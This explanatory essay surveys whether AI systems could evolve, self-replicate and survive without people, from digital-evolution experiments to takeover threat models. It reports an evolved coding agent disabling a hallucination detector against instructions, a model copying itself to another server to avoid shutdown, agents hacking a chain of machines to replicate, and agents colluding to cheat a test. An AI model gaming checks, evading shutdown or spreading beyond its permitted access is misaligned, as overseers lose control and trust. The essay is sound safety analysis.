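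Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. Some programs evolved to do the speed-boosting calculations only some of the time. One that did them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could still speed up afterwards. He eventually solved the problem by tracking each lineage in the main environment and deleting any program that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

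This is close to the deception that Hendrycks fears, although the programs were far too simple to know anything about tests. Ofria had deleted the fast programs that his test could detect, so the remaining fast ones were those it missed. The behaviour even meets Boudry's requirement that real deception must benefit the deceiver, since it led to more copies. But Ofria did reverse the trend, as Boudry and Friederich would expect of a breeder. It helped that he was looking for a change in a single number that he could measure for every program, whereas developers have no such measure of an AI's honesty.

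Lehman and colleagues also collected many cases in which people set an explicit goal and got something else. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored each repair by how many tests it passed. For a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files of correct answers. One variant deleted the files, and then it and all its competitors received perfect scores. In a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by choosing squares so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

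The editors picked these 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories show what can happen but not how often. The variant that deleted the files wasn't selfish in any useful sense, since it raised its competitors' scores as much as its own.

### Replicators from random code

People wrote the first programs in Tierra and Avida. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started instead with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were commands. In each round, the computer joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and split it in two again. While running, a string could overwrite itself or its partner. The researchers did not set a goal or reward any behavior.

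In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over within 16,000 rounds. In 1,000 runs of 128 rounds, they took over only 3 times, so a lucky starting string rarely explained the takeovers. When the researchers planted a working self-copying program among random strings, its copies took over within 128 rounds only 22 percent of the time.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another. Some of the same Google researchers have since cast doubt on this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that could recognise a replicator before it spread. With interacting strings, they had to check about 5 million programs on average to find the first replicator. With strings generated at random, they had to check 29 million if every byte was equally likely, but only 450,000 if about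 half the bytes were commands. Random search had also found replicators in earlier experiments by John Koza, which *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes. Interaction was necessary only for the replicators to take over.

So replicators can arise with no designer and no goal, at least where very short ones are possible. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw one arise in a language called SUBLEQ, in which the shortest self-copying program they could write was 60 bytes long. If all 60 bytes had to be exactly right, a random string of that length would have about one chance in 10¹⁴⁴ of working. A large AI model takes up many billions of bytes, so if AI systems ever start to multiply by themselves, it will be by copying something that people built, not because a replicator appeared by chance.

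### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine is Müller and colleagues' main example of research moving towards the ecosystem scenario. It gets its variation from a language model instead of random errors. Its agents rewrite the code around the model, such as the tools for editing files, but not the model itself.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming problems. The share of problems that the best agent solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, the bug-fixing test, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, the set of coding exercises. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

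The system chooses parents from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and agents with few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be chosen. Keeping an archive helped. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents, and progress was slower when the researchers kept only the latest version. The improvements also carried over when the researchers replaced the original language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the starting agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent.

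Zhang and colleagues chose the tests, fixed the rules for selecting parents, and ran each agent in an isolated environment with a time limit. They found no sign of malicious behaviour, but found a clear case of an agent gaming the measure.

A separate experiment addressed a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote that it had run a tool, and invented the results, when it had run nothing. The researchers scored agents on how well they prevented this. The agents' code added special markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. When the model imitated a tool's output, it tended to imitate the markers too, so a detector looked for them in the model's text. One agent achieved the maximum score of 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the fault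 remained. Another agent made real progress on the fault and scored 1.67.

The agent that disabled the detector was the fittest in the archive, as measured by its score. The agents couldn't see the detector's code while they modified themselves, and the researchers report that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it. But the system kept a record of every change, so people could trace what the agent had done.

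Later systems leave more to the agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes into account the performance of all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools during a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, though this is different from choosing the test that decides which agents have successors.

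People can also select for aggression on purpose. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash one another. Each new program had to compete against all the earlier winners. The programs became better at surviving a wide range of opponents, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. The programs were destructive because the researchers chose a game that rewards destruction.

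### Behaviour that drifts without reproduction

An AI's behaviour can change after release even if nothing copies itself. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) describes experiments in which language models received a record of their earlier choices and rewards with each new task. In one experiment, a model working on mathematics problems lost 0.7 points if it used a coding tool and 0.2 if it did not. The researchers had trained one small model to use the tool, and at first it did so on 57 percent of hard problems. After five easy problems, for which it rarely needed the tool, it used the tool on only 17 percent of hard problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 59 to 45 percent.

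In another experiment, eight agents each decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' money grew by 20 percent, and if too few did, it shrank by 20 percent. Agents that refused kept what they had, so colluding made money on average if the chance of success was above one half. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion reduced the initial rate from 77 to 36 percent. But when two or four were enough, collusion rose over the three rounds as agents saw it succeed. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and the rate fell, often almost to zero.

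The models' weights never changed and no model had successors, so these experiments did not show natural selection among AIs. The strategies arguably evolved, since agents imitated whatever had worked, much as people pick up habits from one another. A model that stops using a tool after a run of easy problems does not seem sinister. The collusion result is more worrying, but whether the same training held up depended on rewards that the researchers had chosen.

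### Language models that reproduce

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built tiny language models that reproduce. Each model produces a text that is both a computer program and a piece of training data. An isolated environment that he calls "the box" runs the program, which trains a new model to produce the same text. Mistakes in the text are the mutations. An AI model wrote the first text, and when Hintze gave nine leading models a similar request, five succeeded.

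He began one experiment with a copier whose offspring were exact copies only about 5.5 percent of the time. Each of 100 models got the same computing budget for its own training and for producing offspring. After 16 generations, the share of exact copies had risen to 92 percent. Two mutations caused the increase, and each deleted only a line break.

In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen parents only by how few resources it took to train them, without measuring their ability to leave descendants. A mutant that barely trained its model therefore filled 99 of the 100 places for parents in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

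Traits that made no difference to selection decayed. One lineage began with models that could answer questions about 100 facts, but after 300 steps in which knowledge brought no advantage, its models could answer questions about 84. Hintze selected another lineage for skill at a simple catching game. It reached a perfect score in 107 steps, while faults built up in the code it used for reproduction. These results suggest that tameness in AIs could also fade once nobody selected for it, provided that the AIs varied. A reader of Boudry's blog suggested instead that feral AI would stay fairly tame, as feral dogs still wag their tails.

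AI systems might not vary when they copy themselves. In another experiment, the models passed on their weights directly, with random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful changes accumulated. Twelve other populations evolved to switch off their own mutations. This gave them an advantage by protecting their offspring from new errors, but like any AI that copies its weights exactly, they could no longer adapt.

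Hintze also trained a copy of one of the smallest available language models on text that the original had produced. After two days of training on a powerful rented chip, the copy beat guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much as the original did. He estimates that making 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card. A hundred cards could do it in about 16 days, so the cost would hinder an amateur more than a company.

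### What computer viruses can and can't show

All of these experiments took place inside systems that researchers controlled. Computer viruses have spread outside such systems for decades, as have worms, which move through networks by themselves. *Viral Life, at Last* (Bardini, 2017) dates the first virus in the wild, Elk Cloner, to 1981. Boudry, who expects an arms race with feral AI, treats viruses and worms as a long natural experiment. He says they have been "constantly mutating", with billions of machines to attack, yet have come nowhere near taking over the internet.

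Viruses show that software can outlive the computer on which it started, and that defenders can tolerate a lot of uncontrolled copying. But calling them "constantly mutating" is misleading. Boudry himself notes, in a paper with Friederich, that most viruses don't vary when they copy themselves, and Ray wrote that viruses and worms can replicate "but fortunately, not" evolve. Some viruses do change automatically, typically by encrypting each copy with a new key. The program underneath stays the same and the key isn't passed on, so offspring inherit no improvement. Programmers make most of the real improvements. The history of viruses is therefore mostly a history of breeding by criminals and vandals, and we can't learn from it how well defenders would cope with software that improved without programmers.

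Rainey (2023) warns that self-replicating AIs could spread out of control, and cites the surprising behaviour of evolving programs as evidence. The programs in Tierra and Avida really evolved, but this evidence is weak because they did so only in worlds that people had designed for the purpose and never had to survive anywhere else.

Ray avoided the fragility that Farmer and Belin saw in virus code by inventing an error-tolerant language of 32 instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents avoided it by using a language model to make sensible changes to ordinary code. A worm that could do the same would have a source of useful, heritable variation that earlier worms lacked, so the earlier worms' failure to take over would be less reassuring. Hintze thinks it is already possible, even without a large model, to evolve a small replicator that exploits a security weakness.

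## Whether AI could keep going without people

Every program in those experiments ran on a computer that people had built, powered and repaired. In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, Bodmer (2022) recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. Bodmer, also a geneticist, thinks this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it.

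He adds that without this ability computers could never threaten our existence, except by accidentally starting a nuclear explosion. That goes too far, since an AI that still needed technicians could do a great deal of harm before its spare parts ran out. But it couldn't outlast us. To do that, it would have to meet four needs:

1. copy its software to other computers and start the copies
2. obtain computing power, by paying for it or stealing it
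3. keep its machines repaired and supplied with electricity
4. make new chips and power plants as the old ones wear out

An AI that met only the first two could go feral, surviving on machines that people maintained without knowing what was running on them. *Limits to control* calls an AI that met all four "fully autonomous", meaning it would not need humans or any other organic life.

### Copying the software

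Any computer can copy a file of weights, but the copy does nothing until someone starts it on a suitable machine. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI systems could both copy themselves and start the copy. They connected 32 downloadable language models, one at a time, to a program that let the model type commands into a computer, and told each system to replicate itself on a second machine. A trial succeeded if the copy ran separately and answered a greeting.

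Each of the 32 systems had ten tries. Eleven succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded seven times each. With so few tries, seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent. One model that succeeded three times had only about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer.

The systems had a lot of help. Their instructions included the passkey for the second machine, which was a separate compartment on the same server and had a powerful graphics chip ready to use. The scripts for starting the model were already among the system's own files, but the systems still had to find them, notice that some necessary software was missing and install it.

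Pan and colleagues also gave one model harder tests. In one, they asked it to read a notice about an upgrade that would permanently shut it down, and to try to keep the system running. The model copied itself to another server. Müller and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that AI has replicated "without explicit prompting". This is accurate, but it makes the copying sound more spontaneous than it was, because the researchers had asked the model to keep the system running, and the notice gave the risk of self-replication as the reason for the upgrade.

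In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave their agents no passkey to the second machine, so the agents had to break into it first. The downloadable model Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, compared with 2 of 36 for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. The Claude models had no access to their own weights and installed a Qwen model instead, so their runs tested hacking and installation skills rather than reproduction.

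In one run, the researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, which was running on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

### From a successful test to lasting survival

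Air and colleagues had prepared all the targets. Each had one flaw that was easy to exploit, no defences, and login details in a place where real companies rarely keep them. The instructions named the target, and every target had a graphics chip large enough to run the model, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable and vulnerable machines would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

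Models that are better at hacking may learn to get past real defences. But better hacking wouldn't solve the shortage of suitable machines, because it can't add a graphics chip to a computer that lacks one.

A line of copies can last only if each copy, on average, sets up at least one lasting successor before someone removes it. Counting refusals as failures, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 59 runs, so a copy would have to try about four machines like the ones in the test to replace itself. A larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6 of 421 runs against the third machine in a chain, mostly because it refused, and at that rate a copy would have to try about 70 machines.

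Copies might have plenty of time to look for suitable machines. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. But the larger model needs a pair of chips that costs $5 to $8 an hour to rent, or up to $192 a day, and anyone paying that much for a machine will probably soon notice that it is running something else.

Copies would also have to keep running after the first day, as software goes out of date, owners wipe machines, and defenders repair the flaws that let the copies in. None of the tests ran long enough to show whether a population of copies could adapt to this. Nor do they show that AIs would try to replicate without being told to. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute's tests up to 2025 found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, even as the models' measured ability to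 replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent.

### Obtaining computers and money

An AI with an income could rent computers instead of stealing them. The smaller Qwen models run on a single chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year, which is less than many freelancers earn.

AI is quickly getting better at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects, but later models have done much better.

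A second measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Air and colleagues cite METR's estimate from early 2026 that the time horizon was doubling roughly every four months. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents completing some tasks that would take people weeks.

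An AI that completes a task only half the time may still earn a living, because a freelancer can lose one client and find another. That success rate isn't enough for tasks that allow no second attempt, such as moving to a new server before the old one shuts down. If an AI had to complete ten such tasks in a row, with a 50 percent chance at each, its chance of completing them all would be about one in a thousand.

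People also found these agents' tasks and supplied their accounts and computers. Banks and cloud companies usually check who their customers are, and an AI can't legally own anything. It might get around this by paying or deceiving someone who can open an account. The AIs that could earn the most are also harder to copy. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models secret, while anyone can download the weaker Qwen models.

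An agent inside an AI company wouldn't need money, because it would already have powerful computers nearby. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to remove. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

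METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to help one another cheat on a hacking test, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Agents that can organise themselves like this might also be able to organise their own survival, but these agents ran on computers that OpenAI supplied and could switch off.

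### Repairing and powering the machines

Software can detect a failed chip and move its work elsewhere, but a technician usually has to replace the chip. Technicians also fix leaking cooling pipes, change pumps and find out why a cable has come loose. A data centre still needs people on each shift, though perhaps only a few.

If 5 percent of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in about 14 years. An AI that started with sixteen times as many chips as it needed would have enough for about 54 years. A stockpile could therefore give it decades to learn to make chips, if the buildings and power supply lasted that long.

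The power supply would probably fail much sooner. A gas-fired power station needs crews at the plant, along the pipeline and in the grid's control room. Solar panels need no fuel and can last for decades, but the electronics that connect them to a data centre wear out faster, and storms can damage both. Large transformers are also hard to replace, because workers still wind much of each one by hand and buyers often wait two years or more for delivery.

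Robots already do a lot of physical work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024. At the Japanese company Fanuc, robots have been building other robots since 2001, for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. But people designed the building around the robots, deliver the parts, and have to return after 30 days.

Repair is much harder to automate than assembly, because machines break in different ways and often in awkward places. At the moment, AI can diagnose a broken pump far better than it can replace it. Robots that could do repairs would probably need the general knowledge of a language model and roughly the dexterity of a plumber. Companies are developing such robots, and AI may speed up that work, as it has sped up software development.

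### A replacement chip, from quartz to data centre

If an AI accelerator (a chip for running AI models) fails and there is no spare, someone has to make a new one. The table shows the stages, from mining the raw materials to installing the chip in a server rack. Machines do most of the processing, but people still do some of the work at every stage.

| Stage | What machines do | What people still do |
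|---|---|---|
| Quartz mine | Dig, crush and wash the rock | Plan the blasting, operate and repair equipment |
| Silicon plant | Extract silicon in a furnace and purify it | Maintain the furnace and pipes, deal with leaks |
| Wafer factory | Grow a silicon crystal and slice it into wafers | Replace worn parts, investigate defects |
| Chip factory | Carry wafers between tools and print the circuits, over about three months | Install, adjust and repair the tools |
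| Packaging plant | Join the processor to memory chips and test them | Supply materials, work out why chips fail |
| Server factory and transport | Place parts on circuit boards | Fit cables and cooling, drive lorries, fly planes |
| Data centre | Detect the failed chip | Install the new one |

Each row relies on other supply chains. To grow the crystal, for example, a wafer factory melts silicon in a crucible of extremely pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene closed those mines in September 2024. They reopened within weeks because crews cleared the roads, repaired the power lines and checked the equipment. The most advanced chip factories also use printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, each with more than 100,000 parts.

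Automating most of this work wouldn't make AI independent. If the chain involves a thousand kinds of job and machines can do 990 of them, leaving any one of the other ten undone can still stop it. Bodmer gives the example of a farm that went from more than 30 workers to three or four. Tractors had replaced the rest, but the farm would still have failed without those few.

A machine population wouldn't have to copy today's industry exactly. It could use older, slower chips that are easier to make, or build power plants that are less efficient but simpler to repair. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that a replicator can rely on a narrow range of ready-made inputs instead of starting from raw materials. Such a replicator could grow while people supplied those inputs, but an AI that had to outlast people would need some way to make them all.

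Ellery (2018), in *Engineering a lunar photolithoautotroph to thrive on the moon*, treats self-replicating machines as an engineering problem, much as the NASA study of lunar mining did. He notes that such a machine has to cope with a real environment, unlike artificial life in a computer. Nothing in physics seems to rule such machines out, since bacteria already build complete copies of themselves from simple chemicals. But bacteria don't need factory-made chips, and nobody has built an industrial system that can make all of its own parts.

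AI differs from the plough in that it can already do much of the first two jobs, and may soon do them reliably. It is still a long way from doing the last two. It's hard to say how long that will take, because the past year's progress in software is a poor guide to progress in mines and factories, where every experiment takes time and uses up materials.

### Needing some people is not the same as needing everyone

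Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on us. But that dependence might not protect most people, even if AI never became fully autonomous. If AI and its supply chain needed ten million skilled workers, those workers would have a strong bargaining position, but the other eight billion people would get little protection from it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled these roles better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have a reason to replace people, and less reason to listen to them afterwards.

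A government that gets most of its money from income tax loses revenue when its citizens are poor or on strike. If it got most of its money from a few AI companies instead, a strike would reduce its revenue much less, but it would lose most of its revenue if those companies left. The companies could threaten to leave unless it passed laws that favoured more automation. Kulveit and colleagues think this sort of process could end in an existential catastrophe even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI was openly hostile.

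*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way that people's loss of influence could lead to deaths: AI takes over so many jobs that people can't earn enough to pay for basic necessities. The danger in this scenario comes from how society distributes food and housing, so the paper looks for much of the remedy in that distribution, not only in the design of AI.

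This differs from the route to replacement that Hendrycks describes, although competition drives both. It could happen even if AIs were honest and obedient. It also doesn't require AI to run even one mine without people, because people could keep repairing the machines long after most of them had lost any say in what the machines were used for.

But people can have influence without being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they are among the most powerful groups of voters. Other people could keep their influence in the same way only if elections, courts and property rights still worked when few people had any economic leverage. That hasn't been tested by retired people, because the workers around them expect to grow old too and so have a reason to protect retired people's interests.

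*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is questionable, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote, protest and block the construction of data centres, and they are likely to do so before they lose that ability. However, a country that slowed AI development might worry about falling behind its rivals.

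Some people might hand over control on purpose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion devoted to an AI godhead, and suggests that a movement to let AI set humanity's goals could still become popular.

### Instrumental succession

*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) describes a similar handover inside AI companies. Earlier writers expected an AI with a fixed goal to protect itself and gather resources to achieve that goal. Estep replies that today's language models have no fixed goal, but take on the goals of millions of users and hold them "as a river contains water".

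Estep points out that companies already protect and expand their models. They guard the weights against theft, raise money, buy chips and electricity, and improve each model's abilities. They do this to make money or to beat their competitors, so it doesn't depend on the model having any such goals. As companies let AI do more of this work, he expects the AI to take on the habits of protecting and expanding the system. He compares this to a self-driving car that learns from its driver and gradually takes over, until the steering wheel and pedals no longer work.

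Estep's main evidence is that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This shows how fast a company can hand over a job, but not that it has handed over the decisions about what to build. Estep himself says that engineers now mostly direct and review the work.

The handover would matter most if AI came to choose which models to train, copy and keep. By Boudry and Friederich's standard, AI is domesticated because people make that choice. If a company's AI made it instead, and managers approved whatever the AI proposed, the AI would in practice no longer be domesticated, even if it had never escaped. The company would also keep buying the computers it needed.

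Taking control back from AI could be difficult. Estep asks whether people would still want to shut down an AI that controlled critical infrastructure. A hospital that had let AI run its wards for ten years might no longer have enough staff who knew how to run them. People could then depend on AI more than it depended on them, even though technicians could still cut its power.

Estep recommends studying the transition and keeping people involved, but he also suggests that humans merge with AI and that the major AI systems eventually merge with one another. Merging the AI systems could end the race between them, but it would also remove the rivals that might restrain a system that went wrong. Hendrycks's alliance of cooperative AIs relies on such rivals. Estep thinks an AI with no competitors would have little reason to expand destructively. He may be right, but the consequences could be severe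 if he is wrong.

### Whether self-maintaining machines would make the Earth uninhabitable

All of this leaves open what would happen if machines did learn to meet all four needs. The researcher Forrest Landry argues that they would eventually kill us, even if their makers had given them the kindest of goals. Remmelt Ellen, in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, presents Landry's argument under the name "substrate-needs convergence", where the substrate is the material of which a system consists. In outline, it runs as follows:

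1. Machines that maintained themselves would have to run their own mines, chemical plants and factories.
2. Their parts and programs would keep changing as they learned, made repairs and built replacements.
3. No control system could foresee and correct all the effects of these changes.
4. Changes that helped the machines to last or multiply would accumulate, including changes that made their surroundings suit them better.
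5. Machines need different conditions from living things, so the Earth would slowly become uninhabitable for us.

This is also natural selection, acting on the components inside an AI system as well as on competing AIs. Ellen compares it to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. Cats then eat the rats and spread the parasite. The rats are far more intelligent than the parasite, but that doesn't protect them. Similarly, a stray piece of code might redirect part of an AI towards making more hardware, without the AI as a whole deciding to.

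Will Petillo sets out a longer version of the argument in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, without saying whether he accepts it. Most of the debate has been about his fifth step, which corresponds to the third step here. In that step, he lays out the claim that an AI would always need more control to preserve its original goals than any system could have.

The main objection is that engineers already keep errors from building up. If three copies of a file each have an independent one in a thousand chance of an error at a particular point, a majority vote among them is wrong there about three times in a million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in a hundred million. Adding copies can make the error rate as low as one likes, and selection can't happen without lasting errors. One of Ellen's critics suggests that an AI could have many copies of itself constantly check one another and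 switch off any that had changed.

Ellen answers that this works for bits but not for more complex faults, such as a neural network that makes things up or the combined side effects of thousands of factories. A checker can compare a file with its original, but has nothing similar to show how a new chemical plant should affect a river. He also argues that imperfect checks favour the faults they miss, as Ofria's speed test did in Avida. In the discussion of *What if alignment is not enough*, a supporter cites a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight despite the company's inspections and two earlier disasters with the same type of plane.

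The example shows that control sometimes fails, which nobody disputes. The argument depends on the much stronger claim that failures must accumulate faster than any possible controller could correct them. Aviation suggests that correction can keep up, since investigators found out why the door came off and airlines inspected the other planes. Petillo says that proving this claim is beyond the scope of his post, and when a commenter asked for the proof, the reply was mostly a request for patience. In the comments on *The control problem*, another reader calls the argument a plausible scenario and says that declaring it logically inevitable weakens it.

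The last step also has a gap. Ellen points out that hardware can survive a much wider range of temperatures than we can, but a machine that tolerates more heat has no need to make the planet hotter, and computers are easier to cool in cold air. Chip factories use poisonous chemicals and very hot furnaces but keep both inside, partly because a leak would ruin the chips. The machines would be more likely to harm us by taking land and releasing waste heat than by making the atmosphere poisonous to suit themselves.

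If nothing limited the machines' growth, their waste heat could be enough to make ecosystems collapse. Landry estimates that this would happen everywhere in less than 500 years. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year from its 2017 level, it would equal 1 percent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs after about 210 years, and about three times the total after 500 years, so his timescale is less outlandish than it sounds. The same calculation applies to a growing human economy, so the danger comes from unlimited growth, whether people or machines are in charge of it.

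One critic argues that a well-meaning AI could also understand Landry's argument, and could move its industry to other planets or shut itself down after helping people prepare. Ellen replies that this assumes the AI would stay well-meaning, which Landry argues it wouldn't. But the AI wouldn't have to stay well-meaning forever. If its goals took even fifty years to drift, it would have most of that time to warn people and hand the factories back to them.

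## Kenneth Harris's model of AIs that design their successors

Landry and Hendrycks predict where selection would take AI over many generations, but they argue mostly in words. Cowen complained about this on Marginal Revolution when he asked Hendrycks for a proper model. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris 2026) provides one. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, supposes that AIs design their own successors while people decide which AIs get computing resources. He finds that selection does not necessarily make these AIs fitter. Under conditions where it does, it also makes them better at deceiving people, if deception earns them more resources.

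### Why fitness rises when offspring are exact copies

Harris begins with the Price equation, which Hendrycks also used. It has one term for selection (the covariance between a trait and relative fitness) and one for differences between variants and their successors. Harris takes fitness itself as the trait. If all successors are exact copies, only the selection term is left. It is the covariance of fitness with itself, which is its variance, divided by the average:

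change in mean fitness = variance of fitness / mean fitness.

This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Variance can't be negative, so without mutation, mean fitness never falls.

Suppose that half of a population has fitness 1 and the other half has fitness 2. The mean is 1.5, and each type is 0.5 away from it, so the variance is 0.25. According to the theorem, the mean should rise by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, to about 1.67. Counting gives the same answer, since the next generation has two members of the fitter type for every one of the other, and the average of 1, 2 and 2 is about 1.67. A generation later the mean is 1.8. It keeps approaching 2 but never passes it, because exact copying produces no new types.

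Mutation brings back the other term, which is usually negative because most mutations are harmful. The type with the most offspring can then lose. If one type leaves 2 offspring each but mutations ruin 60 percent of them, only 0.8 healthy offspring remain and the type shrinks. A type that leaves 1.5 offspring and loses 10 percent of them to mutations still has 1.35, so it grows. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because a broad plateau of moderate fitness beats a high, narrow peak. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect.

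### A tree of possible programs

Genetic mutations are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, so in the standard model a population eventually settles into a stable mix of types. An AI that designed its successor could produce something almost entirely unlike itself, and its descendants would hardly ever return to an old design. They would also have many designs to choose from. Harris calculates that the number of different programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, though nearly all of them would crash or get stuck.

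Harris represents AI evolution as a tree that starts from one program and never loops back. Each branch leads from a program to a successor it might design, and has a probability attached. A program's fitness is the amount of computing resources that people allocate to its descendants. Harris assumes that people can't control which successors a program proposes, but can decide whether to run them. This assumption fits the present, when engineers still direct much of the design work, less well than a future in which AI does all of it.

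Fitness doesn't necessarily rise on such a tree. If each program has only one possible successor, and each successor is half as fit as its parent, fitness falls towards zero. Selection can't prevent this because there are no alternative successors. Harris points out that an AI might design something worse than itself because a temporary decline could be a necessary step towards later success.

### How a less fit program can win

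Suppose that program A has fitness 4 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 2. If each line starts with one copy, A's line is four times as large as B's after one generation. The two lines are the same size after three generations, and after ten generations B's line has 512 members while A's still has 4.

Harris measures this kind of success with the lineage exponent, the factor by which a program's line multiplies per generation in the long run. If Z(s) is the size of the line after s generations, the exponent is

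g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows.

The exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B. A's early lead makes no difference, because the s-th root of 4 approaches 1 as s grows. When both exponents exist, the line with the higher one always takes over eventually.

The exponent is also the geometric mean of the line's average fitness across generations, so for a given ordinary average, fluctuations lower it. A line whose average fitness alternates between 4 and 1 quadruples every two generations, equivalent to doubling every generation. A line with a steady fitness of 2.2 would overtake it, even though the ordinary average of 4 and 1 is 2.5.

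A program can't have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because its descendants are also its ancestor's descendants. Harris illustrates this with a tree on which every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The original program has fitness 1. The first step raises or lowers fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. After a bad first step, fitness is 1/2, and even an unbroken run of good steps can only bring it close to 1. After a good first step, it can approach 2. Any branch with a bad step in its history eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

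Real coding agents also differ in how good their descendants are. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, studied agents that rewrite their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine and another earlier system relied on an agent's own test score, but that score had a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.44 with the best score among the agent's descendants. An estimate that pooled the descendants' results correlated more strongly, at 0.78 and 0.63 on two sets of problems.

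When Wang and colleagues used this estimate to choose parents, their best agent solved 34 of 60 bug-fixing problems, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and their system needed less than half the computing time. If harmful behaviour works the same way, testing an AI for safety may reveal little about how safe its descendants will be.

### When fitness is certain to rise

Harris proves that fitness will rise to its highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and the programs meet a condition called "eta-locking". Under this condition, every program has at least some fixed chance, η (eta), of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original, and its only successors are more locked copies. A company does something similar when it keeps a reliable version of its software running while it experiments with new ones.

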